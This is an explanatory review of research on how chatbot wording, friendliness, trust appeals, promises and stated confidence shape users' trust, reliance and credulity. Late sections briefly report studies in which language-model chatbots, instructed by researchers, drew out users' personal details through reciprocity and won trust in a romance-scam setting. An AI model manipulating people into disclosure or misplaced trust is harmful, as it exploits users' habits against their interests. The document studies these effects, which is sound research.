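# How conversational design affects user trust in chatbots

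## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Conversational design covers the features of a chatbot that shape how its answers come across, including their wording, tone and length, the chatbot's name and voice, and the labels and buttons around the answers. Companies set most of these features through training, written instructions and the interface. Psychologists, computer scientists and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have examined how these choices affect users' trust and whether any added trust is justified.

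Suppose two versions of a chatbot are asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and both wrongly answer Sydney. One replies, "I think it's Sydney, but look it up, because I get these wrong." The other replies, "Happy to help! It's Sydney. You can rely on me for facts like this." A user will probably check the answer after reading the first reply, but the second presents checking as unnecessary. Its last sentence is trust-seeking language, which is wording that encourages trust without giving any evidence for the answer.

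### The basic terms

Trust is an attitude, the user's willingness to depend on a chatbot without checking its answers, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an answer or acting on it, which experimenters can count. Trustworthiness is how far the chatbot deserves trust, which depends on its accuracy, its honesty and whether it serves the user's interests. A hedged answer can be more honest than a cheerful one without being more accurate. Perceived trustworthiness is the user's estimate of how far the chatbot deserves trust. Credulity is readiness to accept a chatbot's claims when they are false, so measuring it requires knowing which claims are false. A survey that only asks people how much they trust a chatbot can't detect it.

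Most of these distinctions are older than chatbots. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people at work as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. It distinguishes this willingness from the act. For example, an employee who distrusts a colleague may still cooperate, and so appear to trust them, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal.

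The standard account of trust in machines is Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which covered research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems. It describes trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about the machine. Trust in turn shapes the intention to rely on the machine, which may or may not lead to action. Workload, lack of time and operators' confidence in their own skill also influence this process. Users' trust ratings on a questionnaire may therefore not match how often they accept a chatbot's answers. For example, a student with a deadline may paste in an answer she doubts, while a lawyer may think highly of a chatbot and still check every case it cites.

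Records of real conversations show what people did but not what they thought, which is the opposite limitation to that of questionnaires. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) collected 368,644 exchanges, mostly from ChatGPT and three rival chatbots, in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could have been checked. In 28.7% of them the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it, and in the rest the user carried on. Users who checked the claim elsewhere and were satisfied also count as carrying on, so the figure measures visible reliance and is weak evidence of trust.

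Many philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for chatbots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that most of them treat trust as reliance plus something extra, and that a common test for the extra ingredient is whether the person relying on something can be betrayed by it. A broken alarm clock disappoints its owner but doesn't betray her. By that test, people may only ever rely on chatbots. The objection to the concept is fair, but the practical problem remains that a user can depend on a false answer without checking it.

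### What people judge when they decide to trust

Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier theories of why people judge another party trustworthy, some with as many as ten factors, and reduced the factors to three. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do you good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the belief that they keep to principles you find acceptable. A person's general propensity to trust adds to all three, and matters most before the person has any information about the particular trustee.

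Their example is a potential mentor. A mentor who knows the company thoroughly can help an employee but may not bother. One with a spotless reputation for fairness may not particularly care about the employee, in which case it would be unwise for the employee to confess mistakes. A kind mentor who doesn't know who should be told what can ruin the employee's career while trying to help. The three qualities can vary independently, so evidence of one is poor evidence of another.

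Lee and See adapted the list of ability, integrity and benevolence for machines. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the system does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, meaning how the system works and whether its methods suit the task. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why its designers built it. An engineer can inform an operator about each by providing a failure rate, an account of the algorithm and a statement of intended use.

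A chatbot's wording can suggest ability, integrity and benevolence without giving evidence of them. A confident tone suggests ability, a promise to be honest suggests integrity, and warmth (the degree to which wording conveys friendliness and good intent) suggests benevolence. Mayer and colleagues expected benevolence to matter more as a relationship develops, because people need time to see how the other party treats them. But a chatbot can sound friendly from its first message, before it has done anything to help the user.

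### Calibrated trust and two kinds of error

People can trust automation too much or too little, which Lee and See call overtrust and distrust. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, losing much of the benefit. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. For a chatbot, this means that users trust an answer more when it is more likely to be right.

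It isn't enough for a user's trust to match a chatbot's capability on average. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and "specificity" for whether it attaches to a particular function at a particular moment. If a chatbot is right four times in five and a user accepts four-fifths of its answers, chosen at random or by how pleasant they sound, the user's trust is about right on average but has no resolution. Out of 100 answers, that user would accept about 64 true ones and 16 false ones, and reject 16 true ones.

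Fogg and Tseng's *The elements of computer credibility* (1999) draws a parallel distinction between two errors, believing what is not credible and disbelieving what is. A warning label that makes users distrust everything will reduce the first error but increase the second, while reassurance does the reverse. Any study of chatbot design that reports only one of these errors is therefore incomplete.

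Older evidence shows that a high trust score is not by itself a sign of credulity. According to Lee and See's review, people with a high general tendency to trust others are no more gullible than suspicious people, and in one study they were better at predicting other people's trustworthiness. In another study, where the machine's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for low scorers. These results concern personality, so they can't establish what happens when a designer changes a chatbot's wording.

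### A worked example

Users' trust in a chatbot can rise while its accuracy stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 75 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The company then makes the chatbot friendlier and changes nothing else. The user now accepts five more right answers and five more wrong ones.

| | Original design | Friendlier design |
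|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Answers the user accepts | 85 | 95 |
| Right answers the user accepts | 75 | 80 |
| Right answers the user rejects | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong answers the user accepts | 10 | 15 |
| Share of the 20 wrong answers accepted | 50% | 75% |

The user has become more willing to accept answers without checking them, so her trust has risen. Her reliance has also risen, from 85 answers to 95, while the chatbot's accuracy is still 80%. She has become more credulous, and now accepts three-quarters of the false answers, up from half.

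The friendlier design did some good by getting the user to accept five true answers she used to reject, but she still makes 15 mistakes. Before, she rejected five true answers and accepted ten false ones, and now she accepts 15 false ones. Whether she is worse off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a false answer does *c* times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the total harm goes from 5 + 10*c* to 15*c*, so the new design hurts her whenever *c* is greater than 1. For a pub quiz, the two mistakes may be about equally harmful. For a tax deadline or a drug dose, accepting a false answer is usually much worse, because a user who rejects a true one can still look it up.

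She has also become worse at telling true answers from false ones. She used to accept 94% of true answers and 50% of false ones, a gap of 44 percentage points. Now she accepts 100% and 75%, a gap of 25 points.

A third design helps her tell good answers from bad, perhaps by linking each claim to a source that she can read. If it worked perfectly, she would accept the 80 right answers and none of the wrong ones. The number of answers she accepts would fall from 85 to 80, so a company that tracked only how often users accept answers would rank this design last, even though it is the best of the three.

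### Why more trust is the wrong aim

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture prompted by failures of trust in banks and public institutions, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to the people who place it only if they place it well. Badly placed trust is valuable to people who deceive others. Bernard Madoff's clients, for example, did not lack trust, but they handed billions to a fraudster. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says that "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." She argues that people should aim to trust only those who are trustworthy.

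O'Neill also explains why surveys are a poor guide to trustworthiness. Pollsters can easily find out whom people trust by asking them, but finding out who deserves that trust is much harder, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy or their promises would fail at once. People are therefore tempted to infer trustworthiness from trust. O'Neill rejects this inference, using the example of an advertiser who claims that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong. Similarly, high satisfaction scores don't show that a chatbot deserves trust.

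O'Neill argues that people need usable evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motive to place trust well. Chatbots seem to supply little of it. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of the answers invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. They give the example of an answer that attributes an application deadline to an agency's "official notice" without showing the notice. Saved records may have lost some links that users saw on screen, so the true gap could be smaller. Even so, an answer that mentions an authority gives the user nothing to inspect unless it also says where to look.

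The political theorist Russell Hardin describes trust as "encapsulated interest" in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002, quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records). I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, and so have reasons of your own to take my interests seriously. On this account, trust rests on a belief about the other party's incentives, and that belief can be mistaken. In *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, Hardin argues that people can't wait for perfect information and have to decide from whatever knowledge they have, which puts anyone who controls that knowledge in a strong position.

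Hardin's account fits a chatbot company fairly well, up to a point. The company wants users to come back, and those who catch it in errors may leave, so it has a selfish reason to be accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection that shows the limits of this reason. In its example, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff decently only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He looks after the interests they would notice him neglecting, but ignores one they don't know is at stake. He is reliable, but few would call him trustworthy. A company that depends on returning customers has the same kind of incentive. It has a strong reason to fix the errors its users discover and much less reason to fix those they don't, and a chatbot's pleasant manner may make users less likely to discover errors.

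### Why people respond socially to machines

A chatbot's manner often affects how people respond to it, and the evidence goes back sixty years. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's statements into questions. If a user typed that they were unhappy, it might ask whether coming here would help them not to be unhappy. Although the program understood nothing, users confided in it and credited it with understanding. Weizenbaum later wrote that short exposure could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". That may be too harsh. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that many users avoided questions that would trip the program up, which suggests that they knew what it was and were helping to keep the illusion going.

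From the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford ran a series of experiments on how people respond socially to computers and other media, under the heading "computers are social actors". People worked harder for a computer that had helped them earlier. They rated the same news segments as better when the television set was labelled "News Television" than when it was labelled "News and Entertainment Television". When asked, the participants agreed that computers are not people and shouldn't be treated as such. Nass and Youngme Moon attributed the behaviour to mindlessness, which in psychology means acting from habit without attending to the situation. A machine that uses words, responds to what you do and fills a role usually filled by a person will trigger habits learned from other people. These triggers are called anthropomorphic cues, which are design features that make a system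 seem human, such as the word "I", a name, a voice or expressed feeling.

Wording can affect how much software appeals to a user, even when the advice is the same. Lee and See report a finding by Nass and a colleague that software using phrases like "You should definitely do this" tends to appeal to dominant people, while software using phrases like "Perhaps you should do this" tends to appeal to submissive people.

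There are two reasons to be careful with this work. First, people can like a computer without believing it. In a 2010 experiment by E.-J. Lee, people were more attracted to a computer that flattered them but also more suspicious of what it told them, and the suspicion disappeared only when a second task kept them busy. Second, the original effects may not last. Researchers who repeated early experiments some thirty years later found that people no longer treated desktop computers socially, perhaps because they had grown familiar with them. People may still respond socially to chatbots, which are far better at conversation than any system Nass had, but results from the 1990s can't replace tests of current systems.

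### The chatbot as salesperson

In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that "trust" means different things in AI policy and in psychology. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group set out seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", including transparency, human oversight and accountability. These describe how companies ought to build systems. Psychologists study what makes people depend on a system in practice. For chatbots, Gulati and Oliver think that is mostly fluent language, human-like cues, quick and consistent replies, and ease of use.

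If they are right, the two can conflict. A chatbot that disclosed its error rate and its use of personal data would come closer to meeting the Commission's requirements, but its users might well trust it less. A regulator could therefore take rising trust as a sign that the rules were working when they were failing. In the worked example above, the perfect third design lowers acceptance for this reason.

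Gulati and Oliver propose thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople, whose goals the company that deploys them sets, rather than as assistants or companions. Good salespeople listen, adapt and make the customer feel understood, and chatbots can imitate all of that. Gulati and Oliver point to plans for advertising in ChatGPT as a sign that the comparison is becoming more literal.

The comparison is useful because it draws attention to whose interests the friendly manner serves, which is also Hardin's question. But they go too far when they write that chatbots' objectives are "rarely aligned with the well-being of their users". They give no figures to support "rarely", and a salesperson can be charming and still sell a good product. Their argument is based on earlier research, not a new experiment, and they call for studies to measure the gap between how trustworthy chatbots seem and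 how well they meet ethical standards.

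## Chatbots that ask for trust or promise help

Chatbots seek trust most plainly when they ask for it ("you can trust me"), claim to be honest ("I'm being honest with you") or express goodwill ("I'm here to help"). Whether a user should trust a chatbot's answer more after reading one of these sentences is a question about evidence with a fairly exact solution.

### What a listener can learn from the words

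Bayes' rule sets out how much a listener should change her mind when she hears something. Suppose she thinks the chance that a speaker is reliable is *p*. Reliable speakers say "you can trust me" with probability *a*, and unreliable speakers say it with probability *b*. Once she has heard the sentence, the chance that the speaker is reliable becomes

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the speaker is reliable, and both reliable and unreliable speakers use the sentence 90% of the time, hearing it leaves her estimate at 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45), or 50%. If unreliable speakers use it only 30% of the time, because someone would punish them when they let people down, hearing it raises her estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. In that case, her estimate falls to 12.5% if the speaker leaves the sentence out.

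How much the statement "you can trust me" should change a listener's trust depends only on how often honest people say it compared with swindlers. If swindlers say it more often, hearing it should lower trust. For example, if swindlers say it 90% of the time and honest people say it 60% of the time, a listener who starts out 50% sure that the speaker is honest should drop to 40%.

The value of a promise to help depends on what an unreliable speaker risks by making it. A plumber who promises good work and does it badly may lose customers, and someone who falsely claims to hold a professional licence can face action from a regulator. But "I'm here to help" makes no claim that a user could show to be false, and a chatbot that opens most of its replies with the phrase will use it before right and wrong answers alike. The likelihood ratio is then close to one, so the phrase is little evidence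 that a particular answer is right. A company could make the phrase informative by offering a refund for wrong answers, or by having the chatbot use it only when an answer is likely to be right, which would make it a statement of confidence.

### Greetings and offers of help

People may respond to the words anyway. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a trivia game. Participants saw a question and the opening of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm happy to help! I believe the answer is", but never the answer. They chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. Relying on the agent won points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking the answer up scored zero. The points had no effect on pay.

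Each experiment had 50 participants. In the greeting experiment, everyone played with two agents that used the same expressions of certainty, but one began a random half of its replies with a greeting. The researchers subtracted each person's results for the plain agent from their results for the greeting agent, because some people rely on any agent more than others do.

| Greeting | Change in rated warmth | Change in rated competence | Change in reliance |
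|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49.2% | +7.3% | +2.9% |
| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +44.8% | +15.3% | +2.5% |
| "Thank you for the question!" | +33.8% | +10.4% | +1.1% |
| "I'm here to help." | +25.5% | +2.8% | +0.1% |
| An offer to assist | +12.7% | +4.8% | +1.7% |
| Average | +33.2% | +8.1% | +1.7% |

The greetings made the agent seem much warmer and somewhat more competent, even though saying it is interested in geography doesn't show that it knows the subject. But they raised reliance by only 1.7 percentage points on average, or about one extra decision to rely on the agent for every 60 questions. "I'm here to help" had no significant effect on reliance. In another of the paper's experiments, reliance was more than 70 percentage points higher with confident wording than with doubtful wording.

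Even the 1.7 points may be noise. Zhou and colleagues mark the average as statistically significant, but their test looks wrong. For a different comparison, a gap of about five points based on 1,000 decisions per agent, they report a *t* statistic of 62, when an ordinary test would give about 2. They most likely resampled their data 1,000 times, a standard technique called bootstrapping, and then treated each resample as a new observation. Almost any gap will pass such a test, because researchers can draw as many resamples as they like. If Zhou and colleagues tested the greetings in the same way, the significance marks are little evidence of a real difference. With 50 people answering 30 questions per agent, chance alone could easily produce a difference of one or two points.

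According to the paper's abstract, people rely 30% more on language models they see as more competent. The researchers grouped participants by how much more competent they judged the greeting agent to be than the plain one, then compared reliance between the groups. Everyone had seen the greetings, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of a greeting. The comparison also can't show why some participants thought more highly of the greeting agent.

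Because the game hid the answers, it also can't show whether greetings make people accept false ones. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested this in *The Decision to Verify*. Each of their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions while seeing a chatbot's answers, three of which were right and three wrong. The chatbot was neutral with one group. With the other, it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed by saying it would "be happy to dive in with you" if they wanted to explore further. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

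The friendly version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (*p* = .030), although the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to an almost fourfold one. Agreement with right answers rose by a similar amount, but the increase was not quite significant (*p* = .057). This pattern looks like the one in the worked example above, where the friendlier design made people more likely to accept both true and false answers.

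Participants' accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong did not fall detectably. One possible reason is that each question had four options, so some participants who agreed with the friendly chatbot's error might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the offer of help from that of the praise, emojis and emotional words, because they appeared together.

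### "You can trust us" in advertising

The most direct experiments on asking for trust come from marketing. Fuan Li's 1999 dissertation *You can trust me* reports two of them. An advertisement with a trust appeal made the brand seem more trustworthy than a similar advertisement without one, and people liked the brand more and were more inclined to try it. In the second experiment, an appeal that gave some reason for trust worked better than one that gave none.

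*Advertising and Brand Trust*, by Danbury, Palazzo and colleagues, describes an experiment that Li and Paul Miniard published in a 2006 journal article, using an advertisement for a fictitious car repair company. Adding "You can trust us to do the job for you" led readers to have more positive thoughts about the company, see it as more trustworthy and have a stronger intention to use it.

A made-up garage is a clean test of perceived trustworthiness because it has no real repair record for the sentence to reflect. Readers judged the garage more trustworthy because of words that any garage could print. But they knew nothing else about the company, which is when a slogan should matter most, and nobody had to leave a car there. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year has better evidence of whether to trust it.

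### When an appeal arouses suspicion

An open request for trust can also backfire. The usual explanation is the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. They argued that people learn over their lives how advertisers and salespeople operate, and use this knowledge when someone tries to influence them. A remark means something different to listeners once they recognise it as a tactic. A customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment until she notices that it always comes just before the price. She then thinks an untrustworthy assistant is at least as likely to give the compliment as a trustworthy one, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is one or below.

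Danbury and colleagues saw this kind of suspicion when they showed nine newspaper advertisements to 77 students in Britain and Italy and asked whether they trusted each one. Offers of something free, or of a good deal, made the students look for a catch. They preferred simple, clear advertisements.

There is slight evidence of the same reaction to a chatbot. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people in Britain a fictional decision about a city's flood defences. The participants read experts' advice to set aside a budget for risks, then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated. The assistant made the same arguments to everyone. For half the participants it praised their questions ("Great question") and used emojis, and for half it tied its explanations to their work or hobbies.

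On its own, the friendly style made the assistant less persuasive, reducing the shift away from the experts by about seven points on a 100-point confidence scale. It did not detectably change people's trust in the assistant or their final decision on the budget. Whatever the style, more than half of those who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that the praise may have revealed an intent to persuade, but they didn't test this, and emojis may simply look unprofessional in a discussion of flood risk. The loss also disappeared when the assistant combined friendliness with personal references, which suspicion of praise alone does not easily explain. When they controlled for the length and readability of the answers, friendliness alone no longer had a significant effect. The study is therefore weak evidence for the persuasion knowledge model,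 although it does count against the idea that friendly phrases reliably win people over. The scenario had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether anyone became more credulous.

### Robots that promise to do better

A chatbot that makes a mistake will often apologise and say it will get things right this time. The closest experiments used robots. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) had people follow a guide robot to a meeting room in a simulated office. The robot went straight there for some participants and wandered through another room first for others. Then a fire alarm sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out by following the robot or finding their own way. The robot was followed by 71% of participants when it had gone straight to the meeting room, compared with 24% when it had wandered and said nothing about it.

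The researchers then had the wandering robot display messages. "I promise to be a better guide next time", displayed on arrival at the meeting room, made no significant difference, but "I promise to be a better guide this time", displayed during the emergency, raised the share of people who followed the robot to about the same level as for the efficient robot. Apologies followed the same pattern. An empty speech bubble did not significantly help, so the effect depended on the words. *When should a robot apologize?*, a follow-up by Nayyar and Wagner, also found that later attempts to win back trust worked better than earlier ones.

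Robinette and colleagues suspect that a promise about "next time" is weak because next time may never come. They may be right, but the late promise worked because it arrived just as people were deciding, even though it gave no more evidence of the robot's ability than the early one. They also tried a third message during the emergency, "This exit is closer," which worked too, although the robot's exit was about as far away as the marked one and participants did not check.

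These results have two limitations. The analysis left out the 29% of participants who couldn't correctly identify afterwards what the robot had said, or that it had said nothing, and a promise that people don't notice presumably has no effect. The robot also led people to a real exit in the emergency, so those who believed its promise were not deceived. The experiment shows that a few well-timed words can restore reliance, but not whether they would do so for a robot that was about to get lost again.

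Later work looked at repeated failures. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* describes an experiment in which 164 people worked with a virtual robot that loaded boxes onto a conveyor belt and sometimes picked the wrong one. It then apologised, denied the error, explained it or promised, "I'll do better next time and get the right box." *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), which covers research by Esterwood and Robert, reports that after three failures none of these responses fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity, and that denials were consistently the worst. People also saw promises from a human-like robot as less benevolent than the same promises from a machine-like one, so a human manner may not make reassurance more convincing. A review in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) also warns that promises may backfire when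 failures repeat.

A broken promise can make people angry enough to act against their own interests. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a shooting game against a robot that told them, "I promise I won't immobilize you", and then immobilised them. When participants could later immobilise the robot, many did, even though the alternative was worth about 30 more points on average. They were more likely to retaliate at the first opportunity if the robot had gloated over the move instead of calling it a slip, and if it had denied the move instead of apologising. Every participant heard the promise, so the experiment doesn't show whether making it increased trust.

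In all these studies, people could see the robot fail. Chatbot users often can't tell when an answer is wrong, and those who never find out have no reason to blame the chatbot for breaking a promise.

### Offering help and asking for it

A system can also ask for the user's help. Liao and Sundar (2021), in *How should AI systems talk to users when collecting their personal information?*, built a mock news recommender called Mindz that asked users for personal data. One version explained that the data would let it help the user find articles. Another said it needed the user's help to improve. A third gave both explanations, and a fourth gave none. All 293 participants got the same recommendations.

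"Power users", who are comfortable with technology, tended to trust the version that asked for help, while others favoured the one that both asked for help and offered it. According to Penn State's own account of the study, *How AIs ask for personal information is important for gaining user trust* (2021), power users saw the request for help as a sign of social intelligence, became more willing to share their data and rated that version's performance more highly. Sundar thinks the usual offer of help may strike power users as patronising. Combining the offer with the request raised privacy concerns for them, which fits the idea that experienced people recognise attempts to persuade them.

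The recommendations were identical, so power users were mistaken when they rated the help-seeking version's performance higher, and they were also more willing to give up personal information. Penn State is therefore too generous in presenting the findings as an ethical way to increase trust without tricking anyone. An honest explanation of why a system requests data is useful to the user, and the one in this study may have been harmless, but the same words would work for a company that meant to misuse the data.

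In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), 502 people talked to chatbots based on large language models, some of which were instructed to draw out personal details. The chatbots with these instructions obtained significantly more information than ordinary chatbots. The most effective strategies relied on reciprocity, the habit of giving something back to someone who has given you something. Unlike Liao and Sundar's questionnaire results, these findings measure behaviour, because the researchers counted what people disclosed.

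### The missing experiment

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of a language model explicitly asking a human user for trust, for example by saying "you can trust me". The closest studies change too many things at once or test something else.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants chatted for seven days with a human partner and with a language model that followed the same instructions. They trusted the model more (*p* = .007), and each partner then asked them to install an app. But a week of attentive conversation is very different from a single sentence asking for trust or promising help, and participants only occasionally doubted that the model was human. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) found that friendly small talk made language models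 easier to persuade with the same arguments. That study tested models rather than people, and the trust they reported on a questionnaire was weakly or even negatively related to how easily they were persuaded.

The missing experiment would be simple to design. One group would see a chatbot's answers, half of them false, with "you can trust me on this" attached. Another group would see the same answers with a filler sentence of the same length, and the researchers would count how many true and false answers each group accepted. However, the experiment would need a large sample. If the effect were as small as the average one in the trivia game, and people accepted about half the answers, a standard test would need nearly 14,000 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few academic studies are that large, but a company with millions of users could run one in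 an afternoon.

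## Stated confidence and longer explanations

Unlike a greeting, a phrase like "I'm not sure" can help users judge whether an answer is right, provided that the chatbot uses it mostly when it is likely to be wrong. Language models have some internal indication of when that is, but users have often been unable to see it in the wording.

### How to measure a model's confidence

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared these probabilities with what people infer from the text.

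The researchers gave GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions with four options, A to D. They took the probability of each letter as the next token and rescaled the four probabilities to add up to 100%. The most probable letter was the model's answer, and its rescaled probability was the model's confidence. For trivia questions without options, GPT-4o mini first gave a short answer. The researchers then asked it whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

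The main experiments had 301 participants, of whom 122 read the models' default explanations. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They never saw the model's own probability, and most lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had to judge the answers largely from what the model wrote.

### Scoring confidence

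Steyvers and colleagues used two scores. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. To calculate it, you sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a bin, *N* is the total number, and the sum runs over all the bins. Zero is a perfect score.

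The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. You take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and count the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence) / (*R* × *W*)

Here *R* and *W* are the numbers of right and wrong answers. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

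Suppose a user reads four answers and rates their chances of being right at 95%, 85%, 65% and 55%. Only the answers she rated at 95% and 65% are right. In the 75–100% bin, her average confidence is 90% and the accuracy is 50%, a gap of 40 points. In the 50–75% bin, her average confidence is 60% and the accuracy is again 50%, a gap of 10 points. Each bin holds half the answers, so her ECE is ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.25. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and she gave the right one more confidence in three of them, so her AUC is 0.75.

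If she took 25 points off every rating, her ECE would fall to 0.15, but her AUC would still be 0.75 because the order of the answers would be the same. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" may similarly correct overconfidence on average without helping anyone find the mistakes.

### What people could tell from the explanations

The models' internal confidence predicted accuracy much better than participants' judgements did. The "matched wording" rows come from a later test, explained below.

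| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People reading default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People reading matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People reading default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
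| People reading matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

When comparing a right answer with a wrong one, the models had higher internal confidence in the right one about 75% of the time. People who read the default explanations were more confident in the right answer only about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably better at judging the answers.

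The overestimate is probably smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, which meant including more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. Someone who expected the usual accuracy would therefore overestimate the model on the selected questions. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

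### Longer explanations

Another 179 people read explanations of three lengths, in which the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version, with moderate statistical evidence of no real difference. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the statements of confidence without regard to whether the answer was right.

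About a hundred words of reasoning therefore made answers more convincing without making them easier to judge. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this may happen because a model that has already produced an answer tends to continue with text that fits it, so even a wrong answer gets a plausible argument.

### Matching the words to the confidence

The researchers used the same experiment to simulate a chatbot whose wording matches its internal confidence. They kept people's ratings of "not sure" explanations only where the model's confidence was low, "somewhat sure" explanations only where it was medium, and "sure" explanations only where it was high. As the table shows, people's calibration and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones both improved for all three models.

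The exact figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, middle and high confidence that scored best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the results for GPT-3.5 were an AUC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203, both still better than with the default explanations.

Asking a model to sound unsure can change its argument as well as its tone. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered a physics question about colliding carts, but one of its "not sure" explanations concluded that a different option was correct. Participants may therefore have been reacting partly to worse arguments. In a follow-up with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their default explanations to sound either more or less confident, and the results were similar.

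Matched wording did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. In all the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

A hedge signals that an answer may be wrong but doesn't show which answer is right. If the model's answer to a four-option question has a 40% chance of being right, the other three options share the remaining 60%, so picking one of them at random would be right only 20% of the time. A person with no other knowledge should therefore keep the model's answer, even though it is doubtful. The hedge is useful mainly to people who can look the answer up, ask someone else or decide not to act on it.

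### From "maybe" to "certain"

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested about a hundred phrases with a version of the trivia game described above. The questions were about the capitals of little-known countries, and the 25 participants again saw only the opening words of the agent's answer.

| Opening words | Chose to rely on the agent |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
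| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Each percentage comes from about 25 decisions, so one changed decision would move it by about four points. Chance could easily explain the gap between "I'm sure" and "I am certain", but not the gap between "maybe" and "certain".

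More worryingly, people relied on answers with no statement of confidence, such as those opening with "The answer is", 86% of the time. That is almost as often as they relied on confident answers (89%) and far more often than on doubtful ones (about 10%), so a chatbot that never hedges will seem confident in every answer.

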